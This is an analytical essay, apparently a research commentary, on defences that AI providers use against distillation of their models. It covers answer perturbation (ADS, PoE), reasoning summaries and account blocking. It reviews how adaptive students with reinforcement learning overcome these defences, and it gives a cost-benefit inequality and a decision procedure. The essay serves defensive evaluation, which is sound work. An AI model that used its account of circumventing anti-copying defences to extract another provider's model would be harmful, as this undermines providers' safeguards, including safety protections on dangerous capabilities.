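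ADS with a DC of 0.30 removed 53% of the Qwen student's distillation gain, but after reinforcement learning that student scored slightly higher than the one trained on undefended answers. Javaheri and colleagues take this as evidence that a defence can appear effective after distillation and fail later.

But the Qwen student scored 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 40.6% when undefended distillation came first. ADS could therefore deny the copier at most 0.3 points, so the result has the same problem as Jiang's. It shows that this copier barely needed the teacher's answers, but gives almost no evidence about whether ADS protected them.

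The Llama results show the opposite. Reinforcement learning alone brought the student to 24.3%. Undefended distillation added 3.6 points to that, but under both ADS settings the student scored below 24.3%. The milder setting removed only 22% of the gain from distillation before reinforcement learning, but all of it afterwards. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. That would still protect the provider, but customers would be using the same worse teacher. They report no error bars for these scores, so differences of a few points may be chance.

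The phrase "easily break" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for ADS. The results are still discouraging for a provider that wants to avoid harming users. Javaheri and colleagues consider even a DC of 0.10 too high for a commercial service. At two weaker settings, the Llama student scored 18.4% and 18.7% after distillation, almost the same as the 18.5% it scored after distillation from undefended answers.

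They also tested the common commercial practice of showing summaries instead of full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained with the help of summaries did about as well on the harder mathematics benchmarks as those trained on full reasoning. The students had only 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not extend to larger models or other tasks. Summaries have a DC of about 0 on a test of final answers, but that doesn't make them worthwhile if they also give little protection.

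If the copier can use reinforcement learning, B should be the student's score after reinforcement learning alone. U and D should come from students given the same reinforcement learning after distillation.

### A decision procedure

1. **Set a ceiling on user loss.** Choose the largest acceptable DC for each important task before seeing any results, and set separate limits for delays, unreadable reasoning and withdrawn features.
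2. **Check that there is a gain to protect.** Train a student on undefended answers and compare it with the best model the copier could make without them. If the difference is within the margin of error, choose another student, teacher or task.
3. **Compare defences at equal cost.** Adjust each one until it has the same DC, at or below the ceiling, and then compare the shares of the gain that they remove. If a defence has no useful effect below the ceiling, reject it.
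4. **Test against adaptive students.** Give the copier at least the matched-utility budget and the features of the real API, and include further training. Use the smallest share of the gain that the defence removes in any realistic test.
5. **Compare with the alternatives.** These include doing nothing and account-level measures, such as query limits or bans for accounts whose combined requests suggest copying.

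For the final step, a provider can estimate whether the defence prevents more harm than it causes. The defence breaks even when the two sides of this inequality are equal, and is worth using if:

G × L > f × DC × V + K

The protection depends on G, the share of the distillation gain that the defence removes, and L, the expected loss from copying without the defence. The cost depends on f, the share of legitimate requests that receive altered answers, V, the value of the service to legitimate users, and K, the cost of running the defence.

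Suppose that V is $1 billion a year, L is $200 million and K is $5 million. These amounts are invented, but the values of DC and G come from Allouah and colleagues' tests of ADS on GSM8K. If the provider alters every answer, f is 1. With a DC of 0.058, users lose $58 million, and adding K brings the total cost to $63 million.

| Test | G | Loss prevented | Total cost | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
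| Passive student | 0.41 | $82 million | $63 million | Yes |
| Adaptive student | 0.09 | $18 million | $63 million | No |

Against the adaptive student, the expected loss from copying would have to exceed $700 million for the defence to break even.

The result changes if the provider alters answers only for suspected copiers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, legitimate users lose only $58,000, so running the defence accounts for almost all the cost. If the detector catches all the copying, the defence still prevents a loss of $18 million and is worth using. In practice G would be lower, because the copier would also collect unaltered answers from accounts the detector missed.

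A provider with such a detector could also block the suspected accounts. A wrongly blocked customer loses the whole service, so DC is 1, and the same false-alarm rate costs legitimate users $1 million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blocking removes 40% of the copier's gain and costs $10 million to run. Blocking then prevents a loss of $80 million at a total cost of $11 million. Altering every answer as well would cost another $63 million and prevent at most 9% of the remaining $120 million loss, or about $11 million.

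The inequality assumes that losses grow in proportion to the scores. Customers might not notice a 6% drop in accuracy, or they might leave for a competitor. A copier might need only part of the gain to produce a competitive model. A provider should therefore repeat the calculation with a range of values for L and V.

The provider benefits when it prevents copying, but customers are harmed by worse answers unless they leave or get a refund. A provider that counted only its own lost revenue could therefore approve a defence that does more harm than good overall.

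### Should users accept some loss?

The best argument for accepting some loss to legitimate users is that copying can harm people other than the provider. A copied model may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and the provider can't withdraw it once others have it. Preventing that might justify many small losses to customers. Even if a copier can overcome a defence, doing so may require more queries, which costs money and gives the provider more chances to detect the copying.

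Javaheri and colleagues believe that existing account-level measures mostly detect copying after it has happened, because copiers spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's claim in October of a large cut in the data reaching distillers suggests faster progress. But a student model may still learn a lot from the answers that remain, so the cut in data does not show how much less distillers gain.

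The argument against such a defence is that users get worse answers every day in return for protection that may not exist. Customers have to work with the answers they receive, while a copier can clean up the data, ask again and continue training. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence can be worse than none if the provider relies on it and stops looking for something better. Customers can also move to a rival that does not deliberately worsen its answers.

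Deliberately wrong answers are especially hard to justify. Customers who can't check an answer may act on it, and the provider can't warn them without also alerting the copier. A refusal at least lets customers know they need to look elsewhere.

Harm to legitimate users is easiest to justify when a defence covers a narrow and dangerous subject. According to Javaheri and colleagues, safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions reportedly foiled an attempt to copy its skills in that area. Such a refusal has a DC of 1 for the questions it blocks and 0 for everything else. Security professionals lose a useful tool, but people who want help with an essay or a spreadsheet are unaffected.

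For general use, the evidence favours account-level measures over altering every customer's answers. On GSM8K, ADS and PoE lowered the teacher's score by 5 to 6 points and an adaptive student's by only 5 to 7. To justify this, a provider would need to expect very large losses from copying, and would still have to show that blocking suspicious accounts couldn't prevent the same losses with less harm to its customers.
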